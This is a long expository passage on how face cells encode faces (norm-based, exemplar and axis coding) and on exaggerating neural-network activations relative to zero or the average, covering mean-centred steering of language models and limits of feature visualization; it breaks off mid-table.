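In *Facial Age Aftereffects Provide Some Evidence for Local Repulsion*, Storrs (2015) builds on earlier work with Arnold and discusses a way to distinguish renormalization from local repulsion. The two accounts predict different changes for the adapting face itself and for more extreme faces, but they predict a shift in the same direction for faces between the adapting face and the average. Tasks that ask people to sort faces into two categories make it difficult to tell the accounts apart, because they mostly measure the boundary between the categories.

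The anti-face experiment did not include this comparison, because all its test faces lay on the same side of the adapting face. The adapting face was 80 percent of the way from the average face to the full anti-face, while the test faces ranged from 10 percent of the way toward the anti-face to 35 percent of the way toward Adam.

Facial age is a better test, because people can estimate the age of faces both younger and older than the one they adapted to. In *Adding Years to Your Life*, O'Neil, Mac and colleagues (2014) had people estimate ages before and after looking at young, middle-aged or old faces. They concluded that age renormalizes. After people looked at old faces, for example, all faces looked younger.

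Storrs objected that the original analysis used only a straight line, which can represent renormalization but not local repulsion. It also predicted people's age estimates after adaptation from their estimates before it, and such a fit looks good mainly because old faces look old both times. When Storrs analyzed the changes in the estimates instead, a curve representing local repulsion fitted at least as well as the line in every condition.

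O'Neil and colleagues (2015), in *Model Fitting Versus Curve Fitting*, replied that Storrs's curves took on values that were implausible and incompatible across conditions. They argued that with more realistic limits, both analyses pointed to renormalization. The conclusion depends heavily on how the curves are constrained, which suggests that the data don't separate the two patterns cleanly.

In *Coding Facial Identity*, Jeffery, Burton and colleagues (2016) found evidence against both of the usual models, narrow channels and two opposed pools. As the adapting faces became more extreme, aftereffects rose sharply and then leveled off, which they took to rule out narrow channels. When people then adapted to alternating faces from opposite ends of a line through the average face, they identified a wider range of faces as the average, whereas adapting to the average itself narrowed that range.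 Two opposed pools can't produce both changes, so Jeffery and colleagues proposed a third channel that responds most to the average face.

A channel of that kind partly fits both accounts. The average has a special role, as in norm-based coding, but the channel responds to a particular location in face-space, as a channel tuned to a stored face would.

Emery and Webster, in *Inferring the neural representation of faces from adaptation aftereffects*, identify a more basic difficulty. Aftereffects reflect both the channels and how later stages read them, so aftereffects alone may not be able to identify the code. Emery and Webster varied the number of channels in a model, how broadly each channel responded, and how later stages read the channels. A later stage might compare the channels' relative activity (norm-based) or treat each channel as a label for a certain kind of face (exemplar-based).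 In some cases, the difference between the two accounts depended more on how the model read its channels than on how many it had.

### Neurons that prefer caricatures

Recordings avoid part of this problem because they measure neurons without relying on a person's judgment. Leopold, Bondar and Giese recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, which processes complex objects and contains many cells that respond to faces. They reported in 2006 that the tuning of cells in its front part was most often centered on the average face. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2023) summarizes the result as showing that caricatures activate these neurons more than the original faces do.

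Giese and Leopold (2005), in *Physiologically inspired neural model for the encoding of face spaces*, used such recordings to compare explicit models of the two accounts. They counted spikes from 157 neurons between 200 and 300 milliseconds after a face appeared. The monkeys saw anti-caricatures, veridical images and caricatures of four women, and lateral images that morphed one woman's face into another's while staying at a similar distance from the average face.

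Both models process the images through the same simulated early stages and describe each face as a vector u of 20 numbers. In the exemplar-based model, each cell has a stored face e and responds with

C × exp(−|u − e|² / (2η²))

where η sets how broadly the cell responds and C scales the result. In the norm-based model, each cell has a preferred direction from the norm m and responds with

C × |u − m| × ((1 + cosine) / 2)^ν

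The cosine uses the angle between the cell's preferred direction and the face's difference from the norm. The power ν sets how sharply the response depends on that angle, and values from 1 to 1.5 fitted the data reasonably well.

The table applies both formulas to faces from the earlier examples, with the norm at (0, 0) and C, η and ν all equal to 1. The exemplar-based cell stores the face at (2, 1), and the norm-based cell prefers that face's direction.

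| Face on view | Norm-based cell | Exemplar-based cell |
|---|---|---|
| Average face (0, 0) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Anti-caricature (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Veridical image (2, 1) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Caricature (3, 1.5) | 3.4 | 0.54 |
| Sideways change (1, 3) | 2.7 | 0.08 |

The norm-based cell responds more to the caricature than to the undistorted image, while the exemplar-based cell responds most to the face it stores. Tuning curves plot a neuron's response against the level of caricature. In the recordings, 78 percent of these curves sloped upward, compared with 76 percent in the norm-based model and 29 percent in the exemplar-based one. The norm-based model predicted 63 percent of the variance in the curves, whereas the exemplar-based model's errors varied far more than the data did. For the lateral images, however, the two models predicted similar shares of the variance, 64 and 62 percent.

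This is fairly strong evidence against cells that each prefer one ordinary face, but weaker evidence against stored examples in general. Giese and Leopold trained the models on 49 ordinary male faces, then tested them on caricatures of women. A different set of stored faces might have done better, especially one with more extreme faces. Giese and Leopold note that norm-based coding is mathematically equivalent to storing exaggerated examples, although the brain would need to know the average to exaggerate them. Their norm-based model is also the traditional one that later failed to reproduce Rhodes and Jeffery's aftereffects.

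### Faces that a cell cannot tell apart

Other recordings suggest a simpler rule. *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) examines a patch of inferotemporal cortex that consists almost entirely of face cells. Tsao also describes the work in *How the Brain Reads Faces* (Scientific American). The team drew cartoon faces that varied in 19 features, such as the distance between the eyes, which ranged from almost cyclopean to just inside the edge of the face. Most tuning curves were ramp-shaped, with the weakest response at one extreme of a feature and the strongest at the other.

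Dehaene concludes that such cells fire most to faces that could never occur, and that this is why people recognize and enjoy caricatures. The first conclusion follows from the ramps, but the second is less secure, because a stronger response doesn't necessarily make a face easier to identify, and people often recognize undistorted photographs just as well as caricatures.

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, extended the idea to realistic faces. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for the positions of its features and 25 for its surface appearance, such as complexion. Then they showed monkeys 2,000 faces while recording from cells in two face patches. Each cell's firing rate was proportional to a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, with weights fixed for that cell. The weights define a single axis in the 50-dimensional space, and the sum is the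 inner product of the face with that axis.

Under this rule, a cell's response shouldn't change when a face changes only at right angles to the cell's axis, however different the face looks. Chang tested this during the recordings by finding a cell's axis and generating faces along a line perpendicular to it. The faces looked very different, but the cell responded the same way to all of them.

The sideways change in the table, from (2, 1) to (1, 3), is of this kind. It leaves the face's projection onto the preferred direction at 2.2, so an axis-coding cell's response stays the same. The norm-based cell's response rises from 2.2 to 2.7, because with ν = 1 its formula equals half the projection plus half the distance from the norm. The exemplar-based cell's response falls from 1 to 0.08. Chang's result therefore counts against both the norm-based and exemplar-based formulas, at least for the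 cells in those patches.

Axis coding doesn't by itself require a norm. Tsao describes each axis as measuring how far a face deviates from the average, but subtracting the average before taking the weighted sum only shifts the cell's response by the same constant for every face. A different resting level would cancel that shift.

An image that drives a cell strongly gives only limited information about what the cell represents. Suppose a cell gives a weight of 3 to eye spacing, 4 to hair darkness and 0 to jaw width. A face with average eyes and very dark hair, at (0, 5, 0), produces a response of 20. So does a face with wide-set eyes and slightly dark hair, at (4, 2, 0), and so does that same face with a much narrower jaw, at (4, 2, −6). Someone who saw only the first face might think the cell detects dark hair, while someone who saw only the third might think it responds to narrow jaws.

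In Chang and Tsao's 50-dimensional space, a cell's strong response gives information about only one direction. The cell's preference therefore can't explain the picture's features along the other 49. In a feature visualization, those features might come from the starting image, the natural-image prior, or side effects of the search.

Units in artificial networks have this property by construction. Each one computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so changes to those activations at right angles to the unit's weights don't affect it. When the study came out, Tsao suggested using the same approach to work out what units in deep networks encode, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers decipher the enigma* (2017).

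An activation caricature leaves less of the image undetermined than a picture of a single unit does, and much less if the search raises all the responses in proportion. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct a face almost perfectly from many cells because the cells had different axes that together covered the whole space. A caricature likewise uses every unit in the layer.

In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) dispute that it "cracked the code" for recognizing individual faces. They point out that others had long proposed that many cells jointly represent each face, and they call the rival idea of one cell per person a straw man.

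The axes may also correspond to individual facial features rather than to the whole face. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) describes an experiment that swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different monkeys in realistic images. The cells responded mostly to individual features and very little to particular combinations. A caricature could therefore make such a cell respond more strongly just because it enlarges the eyes, even if the face no longer resembles the person.

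Axis coding also doesn't fully explain how people compare faces. In the experiment by Ross, Hancock and Lewis, people noticed changes at an angle to the line from the average face more easily (a threshold of 62 percent on the experiment's scale) than changes along it (73 percent). If the axes pointed evenly in all directions and the cells were equally noisy, people should notice a change of a given size equally well in any direction.

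### A code that changes as the monkey looks

A cell with a single fixed axis should respond less as a face becomes more extreme in the direction opposite the one the cell prefers. If the axes point in random directions, about half of all tuning curves should slope downward. In Giese and Leopold's data, 78 percent sloped upward, which suggests that something else reduces the response to average-looking faces, unless the sample of curves was biased toward each cell's preferred faces.

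Koyano and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Suppression of Average Facial Structure Shapes Neural Tuning*, found such an effect in three face patches. The cells first responded to any face, but then their response to faces close to the average dropped, while their response to more distinctive faces held up. The cells also began to fire more in sync at that point, which suggests active inhibition. Control experiments showed that the drop wasn't an artifact of the cells becoming less responsive after seeing many similar faces.

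This supports a role for the norm, but as something the brain suppresses after the first response. Timing may explain part of the disagreement between studies, because whether a cell looks norm-based can depend on when researchers count its spikes. Giese and Leopold's window of 200 to 300 milliseconds probably captured the later stage.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed that cells' axes change over time. They recorded from three macaques that saw more than 1,000 faces and 1,392 other objects, and calculated each cell's axis for each successive 20-millisecond window. They used activations from a late layer of AlexNet to define the space in which the axes lie.

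For about the first 100 milliseconds, cells responded along roughly the same axis for faces as for objects. That axis pointed toward the part of the space where faces lie, which makes it useful for telling faces from other things. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the face axis of 62 percent of the cells in one patch reversed in the two dimensions along which the images varied most. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. Neither change happened for objects.

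The change was so thorough that a decoder Shi and colleagues trained on early responses failed completely on later ones. With enough cells, the later responses also identified individual faces better. Shi and colleagues add that She and colleagues had earlier found another late change of axis, which depends on whether the monkey knows the stimulus.

For a cell that reverses, exaggerating a face along the early axis would strengthen the first response but, in those two dimensions, weaken the later one. A single picture of what the cell prefers would not show this change. Image classifiers such as AlexNet have no comparable later stage, because they process an image in one pass and each unit's weights stay the same throughout. When Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on AlexNet's units, the face and object axes remained correlated. The comparison between face cells and network units therefore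 seems most reliable for the first tenth of a second.

The purpose of the switch is open to debate. Shi and colleagues interpret it as a change from detecting a face to identifying it. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort says it could also reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience. The cause is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues favor connections within each patch as the explanation, and show that a simple network in which cells inhibit one another can reverse its axes. But Tsao told The Transmitter that they don't have "clinching evidence".

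If inhibition between cells is the cause, the brain might suppress what faces have in common without storing an average face. The average would then affect the code, as norm-based accounts claim, but only because of which faces the cells respond to, which is closer to the exemplar-based view. Recordings have made simple versions of both accounts hard to defend for these patches, because the cells don't each respond most to one ordinary face, and their earliest responses don't encode distance and direction from a fixed norm.

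Evidence from people is less direct and points to different codes in different places. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* compared models with brain scans of the fusiform face area, a human region that responds strongly to faces. Ramp-shaped tuning explained the scans better than exemplar tuning, but a model made only of simple image filters also outperformed exemplar tuning, so the scans may be weak evidence about face-space. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) reports axis coding of objects in about 41 percent of the visually responsive recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44 percent in the right.

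Cao and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in the amygdala and hippocampus, where they recorded from 3,581 neurons in 19 neurosurgical patients. Some of these neurons responded to faces from a particular region of face-space, regardless of whose face it was or whether it was familiar. The region also predicted how the neuron would respond to new faces. This resembles exemplar-based coding in that the response depends on location, but each region covers a group of similar faces rather than one stored face. If such a region has an outer edge, exaggerating a face far enough would move it out of the region and weaken the neuron's response, even as an axis-coding cell in the visual cortex responded more strongly.

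## The reference point from which a response is exaggerated

A face caricature enlarges a face's differences from the average face. The scores that guide activation caricatures instead enlarge the whole response, measured from zero. The two procedures agree only if the average activation is zero, which is rare in an image classifier. Most units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, so any of these that responds to some images has an average above zero.

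### Zero against the average

Suppose a layer has one unit for fur and one for grass, with average activations of (4, 4) over many photographs. A fox photograph produces (6, 3). Its difference from the average is (2, −1), meaning more fur and less grass than usual. Tripling the response from zero gives (18, 9). Tripling the difference and adding it to the average gives (4, 4) + (6, −3), which is (10, 1).

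Both targets have extra fur, but only (10, 1) preserves the photograph's shortage of grass. The photograph has less grass than average and (10, 1) has almost none, while (18, 9) has more than twice the average. Someone who saw (18, 9) rendered as a fox in deep grass might conclude that the photograph was notable for its grass, rather than for how little it had.

Multiplying a response h by k gives kh, while multiplying its difference from the average m by k and adding m back gives m + k(h − m). The first target exceeds the second by (k − 1)m, which is (8, 8) in the example and is the same for every photograph. A caricature made from zero therefore adds some of whatever the network responds to in ordinary images, and adds more as k increases.

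The point (18, 9) differs from the average by (14, 5), which points 46 degrees away from the fox's own difference of (2, −1). Further exaggeration widens the angle toward 53 degrees. The first premise of the caricature argument, that the optimization moves along the distinguishing direction, is therefore false here even if the search reaches its target exactly.

The reference point also affects which images count as similar. If a meadow produces (3, 6), its vector is 37 degrees from the fox's when both are measured from zero. When both are measured from the average, the vectors become (−1, 2) and (2, −1), which are 143 degrees apart.

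A researcher can exaggerate from the average by subtracting m from both vectors in Lucid's score. When the power p is 2, this subtraction reverses the ranking of the two responses.

| Response | Score from zero | Score from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Tripled from zero, (18, 9) | 135 | 11 |
| Tripled from the average, (10, 1) | 55 | 15 |

Subtracting the average doesn't remove the score's bias toward long vectors. With the inner product alone, (18, 9) would still score higher than (10, 1), by 23 to 15.

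Exaggerating from the average also has a limit that exaggerating from zero lacks. The grass unit can fall by only 4 before it reaches zero. Multiplying the difference by 5 would require (14, −1), which the layer can't produce. At a factor of 10, the closest possible response is (24, 0), whose difference from the average is about 15 degrees away from the direction of (2, −1). Mahendran and Vedaldi's step of replacing negative entries with zero would distort the difference more, changing (2, −1) to (2, 0) and removing the information that grass is scarce.

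The choice between zero and the average matters more when the average lies farther from zero. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) measured this distance for CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. CLIP's final activations can be negative, so they could have averaged zero, but the average image vector was 0.94 times as long as the typical difference between an image's vector and that average. For a typical photograph, exaggerating from zero and from the average would therefore point in directions about 43 degrees apart.

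A few units account for most of this offset. Some of them distinguish images from captions, and two were enough to do so with 100 percent accuracy. Exaggerating a photograph's vector from zero would therefore partly exaggerate what marks it as an image.

The average is a poor guide to what distinguishes one photograph, but this offset can still help CLIP do its task. When Levi and Gilboa shifted the image vectors toward zero, CLIP's training loss fell for pairs it had matched correctly but rose for those it had mismatched. The best overall position was close to the original one.

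### Centring and whitening

Subtracting the average is called centring. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) gives the usual formula for combining it with whitening:

whitened vector = W(x − μ)

Here x is the activation vector and μ is the average activation. The matrix W whitens the activations so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction.

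Centring moves the reference point, while whitening changes how the score measures distances and angles. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 4 for fur and 1 for grass, and the two are uncorrelated. Measured in standard deviations, the fox's difference of (2, −1) becomes (0.5, −1), so its low grass activation is now more unusual than its high fur activation. Tripling gives (1.5, −3), which converts back to (10, 1), the same target as before.

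Whitening does change the penalty for missing that target. An image that produces (10, 4) has the extra fur but an ordinary amount of grass. Its difference from the average points 27 degrees away from the target direction before whitening and 63 degrees away afterward, so a score that penalizes angles would push the search harder to remove the grass.

Whitening without centring wouldn't solve the problem of the reference point, because tripling a whitened vector from zero and converting it back still gives (18, 9).

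*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* averages activations, but for a different purpose. It runs one million photographs through a network and records the activation vector at one random position in each. It then arranges these vectors on a flat map with similar ones close together, divides the map into a grid, and makes one picture from the average vector in each cell.

Averaging the activations within a cell cancels the peculiarities of individual photographs but keeps whatever all photographs share. The atlas's score then measures the averaged activation from zero, so what the photographs share should appear in every picture. This is probably less misleading in an atlas than in a single caricature, because viewers can compare neighboring pictures and discount what they have in common.

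The average may also help explain why whitening improves the atlas's pictures. If W is calculated from activations measured from zero, activations are very large in the direction of the average, so whitening shrinks them in that direction, which partly has the effect of centring. Suppose fur and grass each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 around (4, 4). The direction in which both units increase equally then accounts for 90 percent of the squared length of the fox's vector before this kind of whitening and about 21 percent afterward.

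### Averages of a class and images without information

A response can be exaggerated relative to the average over all photographs or over a narrower group, such as dogs. Suppose a fox produces (9, 5), where the first number is for fur and the second for a narrow snout, while the average photograph produces (3, 3) and the average dog (9, 3). The fox differs from the average photograph by (6, 2), which is mostly fur, and from the average dog by (0, 2), which is only the snout. Both references are valid, but the exaggerated picture depends on which one is used, so a caption should state it.

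*Probing the Probes* includes a method of this kind. It takes the average activation over images that contain a concept, such as a car, and subtracts the average over images that don't, which gives a direction for the concept. This removes anything the two sets share equally. Pictures made from these directions usually looked the same as pictures made from directions a trained classifier found.

Both kinds of direction can include things that merely accompany the concept. The picture for "car" contained vegetation and road. To measure these associations, the experimenters trained other classifiers only on images without the concept, including some that an earlier classifier had mistaken for it. These classifiers identified the concept with 74 percent accuracy on average, compared with 81 percent for ordinary classifiers. So a class average removes what photographs of cars share with other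 photographs, but not the roads that usually appear with cars.

Zero is also a reasonable reference point, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation of zero contributes nothing. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to build an image that carries no information to a classifier's last layer. It optimizes the image until that layer's input is as close to zero as possible, leaving only the layer's built-in constants to determine the category scores.

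One way to test methods that rank pixels by importance is to replace the supposedly important pixels with a neutral filling and measure how much the network's score drops. In a comparison of more than 15 methods, the choice of filling changed which one did best. For most standard fillings, classifiers confidently assigned a category to an image made of nothing else, even though black or gray patches look empty to people. An optimized image used as the filling removed information more effectively and stayed closer to the training images.

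The optimized image also differed greatly from one network to another, so no single image can serve as a neutral reference for comparing networks. Zero is not a typical response either. Picard and colleagues note that the distance from zero to the nearest training image depends on the shortest vector that any training image produces.

The position of zero is also partly arbitrary. An engineer could add 10 to both units' outputs and adjust the next layer's constants to compensate, without changing the network's answers. The fox would then produce (16, 13) and the average photograph (14, 14). Tripling the fox's values from zero would give (48, 39), or (38, 29) after subtracting the added 10s, instead of (18, 9). The fox's difference from the average would still be (2, −1). Zero does have a special role in real networks when they replace negative sums with zero, but that doesn't make it a good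 starting point for showing what distinguishes one image.

### Centring in language models

The clearest test of centring comes from language models, where researchers can add a direction to the activations and see how the text changes. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues averaged a model's activations over stories of one genre to get a direction for that genre. They describe each activation as the sum of a part due to the genre, an offset that all text shares, and noise. Averaging removes most of the noise but keeps the offset.

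They then listed the words that best matched each direction in GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the top five words for fantasy, science fiction and sports were identical, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the average over general training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering". The three uncentred directions had been mostly the same offset, as the (k − 1)m surplus predicts for caricatures made from zero.

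Centring also improved the model's behavior. In one experiment, the added direction was meant to make GPT-J perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 45.7 percent with centring and 29.2 percent without. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French.

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) likewise attributes the benefit of centring to removing an offset that dilutes the direction. This explanation is incomplete, because centring didn't help at every layer, and Jorgensen and colleagues found that differences in the offset between layers didn't seem to predict where it would help. These results support centring the target, but they don't show that a search for an image could reach it, because adding a direction to activations involves no such search.

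### Networks tested on face caricatures

The case for exaggerating from the average would be stronger if trained networks represented inputs by their difference from an average. Researchers have tested networks on caricatured faces since at least 1990, but good performance on caricatures is weak evidence that a network represents inputs this way.

In *Caracature Recognition in a Neural Network*, Tanaka (1990) trained a very small network to recognize three imaginary people. Each face was a list of eight features, each present or absent. The network had three output units, one per person, and each computed a weighted sum of the features. The training examples were versions of the three faces with one feature changed. Tanaka then made caricatures by exaggerating each face's difference from the average of the three by 25 percent.

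The caricatures activated the correct unit more strongly than the original faces did, and suppressed the other two units more. The network had never learned exaggerated faces. Training had given the largest weights to the features that best distinguished each person, so enlarging those features raised the response. Tanaka concluded that a caricature advantage doesn't require exaggerated memories.

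The network's success at telling the three people apart doesn't require a stored average either. Suppose the network had learned perfectly, so that each face produced 1 in its own unit and 0 in the others. The average of the three faces would produce one-third in every unit. A 25 percent caricature of a person, exaggerated from that average, would then produce about 1.17 in the correct unit and −0.08 in the others. Exaggerating from zero instead, by multiplying all the features by 1.25, would produce 1.25 and 0. The gap between the correct unit and the others is 1.25 in both cases, so we can't tell from that success which reference point, if any, the network used.

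In a network of weighted sums, the advantage also keeps growing as exaggeration increases. People, however, recognize strongly exaggerated drawings more slowly than moderately exaggerated ones. Tanaka acknowledged this flaw in the model and suggested adding an intermediate layer.

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (Hill, Parde and colleagues, 2018) tested much larger networks. The main one had 101 layers and was trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. It represents each face as a vector of 512 numbers and compares faces by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, measured from zero. The test images came from laser scans of 140 heads, seen from five viewpoints under two kinds of lighting. A computer model of head shape and coloring reduced each person's difference from the average head to 25, 50 or 75 percent, or raised it to 125 percent.

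The table shows how often each network would rate two images of the same person as more similar than two images of different people of the same sex. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Strength of identity | Main network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| 50% | 0.979 | 0.911 |
| 75% | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| 100% (undistorted) | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 125% (caricature) | 1.000 | 0.998 |

As in people, the harm from anti-caricatures is much clearer than any benefit from caricatures, but the undistorted faces left almost no room for improvement, so the underlying similarity scores are more informative. Caricaturing lowered the main network's similarity scores for images of different people but hardly changed the average score for images of the same person. An undistorted face was about as similar to its 125 percent caricature as to its 75 percent anti-caricature. So the caricatures helped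 by increasing the contrast between people, as exemplar-based accounts propose, and not by matching the original better.

Caricatures can be easier for a network to tell apart even if it never compares faces to an average. If we treat the fox and the meadow as two faces, at (6, 3) and (3, 6), with the average face at (4, 4), the angle between them, measured from zero, is 37 degrees. Reducing both differences from the average to 25 percent shrinks the angle to about 10 degrees, and raising them to 125 percent widens it to 44. A network that uses only this angle will therefore distinguish the caricatures more easily. Tripling both vectors from zero would not help this network, because the angle stays at 37 degrees.

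The networks of Hill and colleagues also recorded more than identity. A simple calculation on the main network's 512 numbers could recover the viewpoint to within about 6 degrees on average and identify the lighting 95 percent of the time. Faces at 25 and 50 percent strength tended to group by viewpoint, lighting and sex instead of by person. If the network had placed the average face at zero and recorded only each person's difference from it, weakening a face would have shortened its vector without changing its direction, and identification wouldn't have suffered.

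Exaggerating a face's identity can also make its sex harder to judge. Bülthoff, Manno and Zhao (2023), in *Varying sex and identity of faces affects face categorization differently in humans*, asked people to say whether faces were male or female. They made anti-caricatures with 60 percent of each face's difference from the average face of the same sex, and caricatures with 140 percent. They also trained classifiers for the task on activations from three object-recognition networks. The table gives the percentage correct. The human results are for faces that none of the participants knew.

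| | Anti-caricature | Undistorted | Caricature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 89.4 | 86.2 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 88.7 | 55.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 81.0 | 100 | 74.2 |

Only AlexNet showed the same order as people, and its accuracy on caricatures was close to guessing. The third network, ResNet50, showed no significant effect. The differences come from 27 faces and classifiers trained on 122, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that one network's response to caricatures is a poor predictor of another's.

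The human result shows a drawback of using a group average as the reference point. Exaggerating how a man's face differs from other men's makes it less typical of men. Similarly, exaggerating a fox relative to the average fox would emphasize that animal's distinctive features but might make it harder to recognize as a fox.

### What direction and length carry

Many face networks learn to encode identity in a vector's direction, measured from zero. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) describes a common training method, CosFace, which rescales every face's vector to the same length before comparing it with the directions that represent different people, so length can't affect the comparison. Some other methods do use length in training, such as MagFace, one of the face networks listed in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

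Here, as in norm-based coding, direction identifies the person, but it is measured from zero rather than from the average face. Length may also have a different meaning. In norm-based coding, a longer vector means a more distinctive face. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), where "norm" means length, examines networks that learn from images without labels. Images with longer vectors were easier to classify correctly from their direction, and human labelers were more confident and agreed more about them. Length therefore seems to reflect how confident the network is. Lengthening a vector from zero might then produce a clearer example of something without making it more distinctive.

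Results from CLIP also favor measuring from the average. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) compares the length of each input's vector with the input's typicality, defined as its average cosine similarity to other inputs. In one version of CLIP, the correlation was 0.86 for length measured from zero and −0.66 for length after centring and whitening. After those steps, longer vectors tend to belong to more unusual inputs, which suits caricature because it exaggerates what is unusual.

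The pattern may not hold everywhere. Levi and Gilboa measured caption vectors from zero in a different version of CLIP and found that the longest belonged to odd captions such as "I am not sure what this image is". *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) avoids relying on length by whitening the vectors and then using their direction to represent meaning.

Even with the average as the reference, exaggerating a face and exaggerating a network's code for it are different operations. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026) measured how close each face was to the average of its demographic group, first by the positions of 468 points on the face and then by the codes of several networks trained to generate faces. The correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.455 to 0.544, which means they share less than a third of their variance. The codes therefore preserve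 only some of what makes a face's shape typical or distinctive.

Centring also does not determine how far to exaggerate. Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP's image vectors lie in a thin shell around their average, at a mean distance of 7.59 with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Exaggerating a typical image's difference from the average by 50 percent would put it at a distance of about 11.4, almost nine standard deviations beyond the mean distance. A caricature can therefore start from the average and move in the right direction, yet still require a response far outside the range that ordinary images produce.

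## Whether stronger responses come from the same processing

The fourth premise of the caricature argument is that a stronger response means more of the same content, produced by the same processing. The earlier example of the unit that adds pointed ears and orange color shows that the strength of a response isn't enough to tell whether this is true. To test the premise, researchers have to examine the processing that leads to the response, or check whether what causes the strong response also drives the response in ordinary images.

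### Following a picture through the layers

Geirhos and colleagues studied an unaltered GoogLeNet (Inception-V1). They visualized units in the last layer because training assigns each of these a category, which makes clear what should activate it. For each of ten randomly chosen categories, they made ten pictures by standard feature visualization, starting from noise. They then compared the activations these pictures produced with those produced by photographs of the same category, across the network's 138 layers and sublayers.

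They used a rank correlation, which orders a layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each of two images and measures how well the two orders agree. Doubling every activation would leave the order unchanged, so a picture doesn't score lower just for producing a stronger response.

A score of 1 meant the average similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant the average between photographs of different categories. Suppose that at one layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.20, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization at 0.22. The visualization scores 0.2 because 0.22 is a fifth of the way from 0.20 to 0.30.

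The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, a photograph of a cat had about as little in common with a visualization of "cat" as with a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs.

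Some rise toward the end is unsurprising, since the search rewards a strong response from the chosen unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers can arise in different ways.

Nguyen and colleagues discuss pictures that maximize a "bell pepper" unit, which often show scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin. Or adding more pieces may be easier than keeping a whole object coherent, because the search changes pixels individually. Either way, a picture full of fragments could activate the detectors for parts in a very different pattern from a photograph of one pepper, so the unit's response to each could come from different processing.

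A reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored badly just because they were unfamiliar to the network. Geirhos and colleagues drew new baselines from two other collections of photographs, one with the same categories as ImageNet but harder for standard classifiers, and one with none of ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same category within either collection still resembled one another inside the network much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, though the visualizations may be much more unfamiliar than these photographs.

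The low scores in the earliest layers are the least worrying. Those layers respond to edges and colors, and a good visualization of a cat could have different edges and colors from a photograph of one. The scale can also magnify small differences in layers where photographs of the same category are barely more alike than photographs of different categories. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where that gap in similarity was below 0.01. They put more weight on the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and a visualization of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one.

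The result covers ten categories in one network, and it concerns activation maximization, not activation caricatures. The earlier layers may respond to a caricature more as they did to the photograph than they would to an image made by activation maximization, but the caricature's score does not require this.

A picture can also pass this test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs of cows that always stand on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass but its visualization shows realistic cows in a field, the picture will activate much the same units as the photographs do, and nobody will notice that the cows are irrelevant to the unit.

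Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its outputs for photographs hardly change. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and come up with hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

### What the maximum leaves unsettled

A better search might find pictures that the network processes more like ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also asked what a viewer could learn if the search worked perfectly. Their theorem treats a unit as a function that takes an image, with pixel values between fixed limits, and returns a response between 0 and 1. The viewer sees the images with the highest and lowest responses, knows both responses, and may use any rule to predict the response to every other image.

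A viewer who always predicts a response halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for many broad classes of function. Whatever rule the viewer chooses, each of these classes contains a function that fits everything the viewer has seen but differs from the rule's prediction for some image by at least half the range.

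Suppose two units respond only to how much orange an image contains, and each unit's response rises from 0 for an image with no orange to 1 for a fully orange one. The first unit barely responds until the image is half orange, then its response climbs steeply. The second unit's response climbs steeply at first and is already near 1 when the image is half orange. Perfect visualizations of the two units would be identical, because the same images produce their weakest and strongest responses, even though the units respond very differently to a half-orange image.

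The theorem also covers the easier question of whether the response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Whether the viewer can answer it depends on what they already know about the function.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the extremes settle which end a new response is closer to? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
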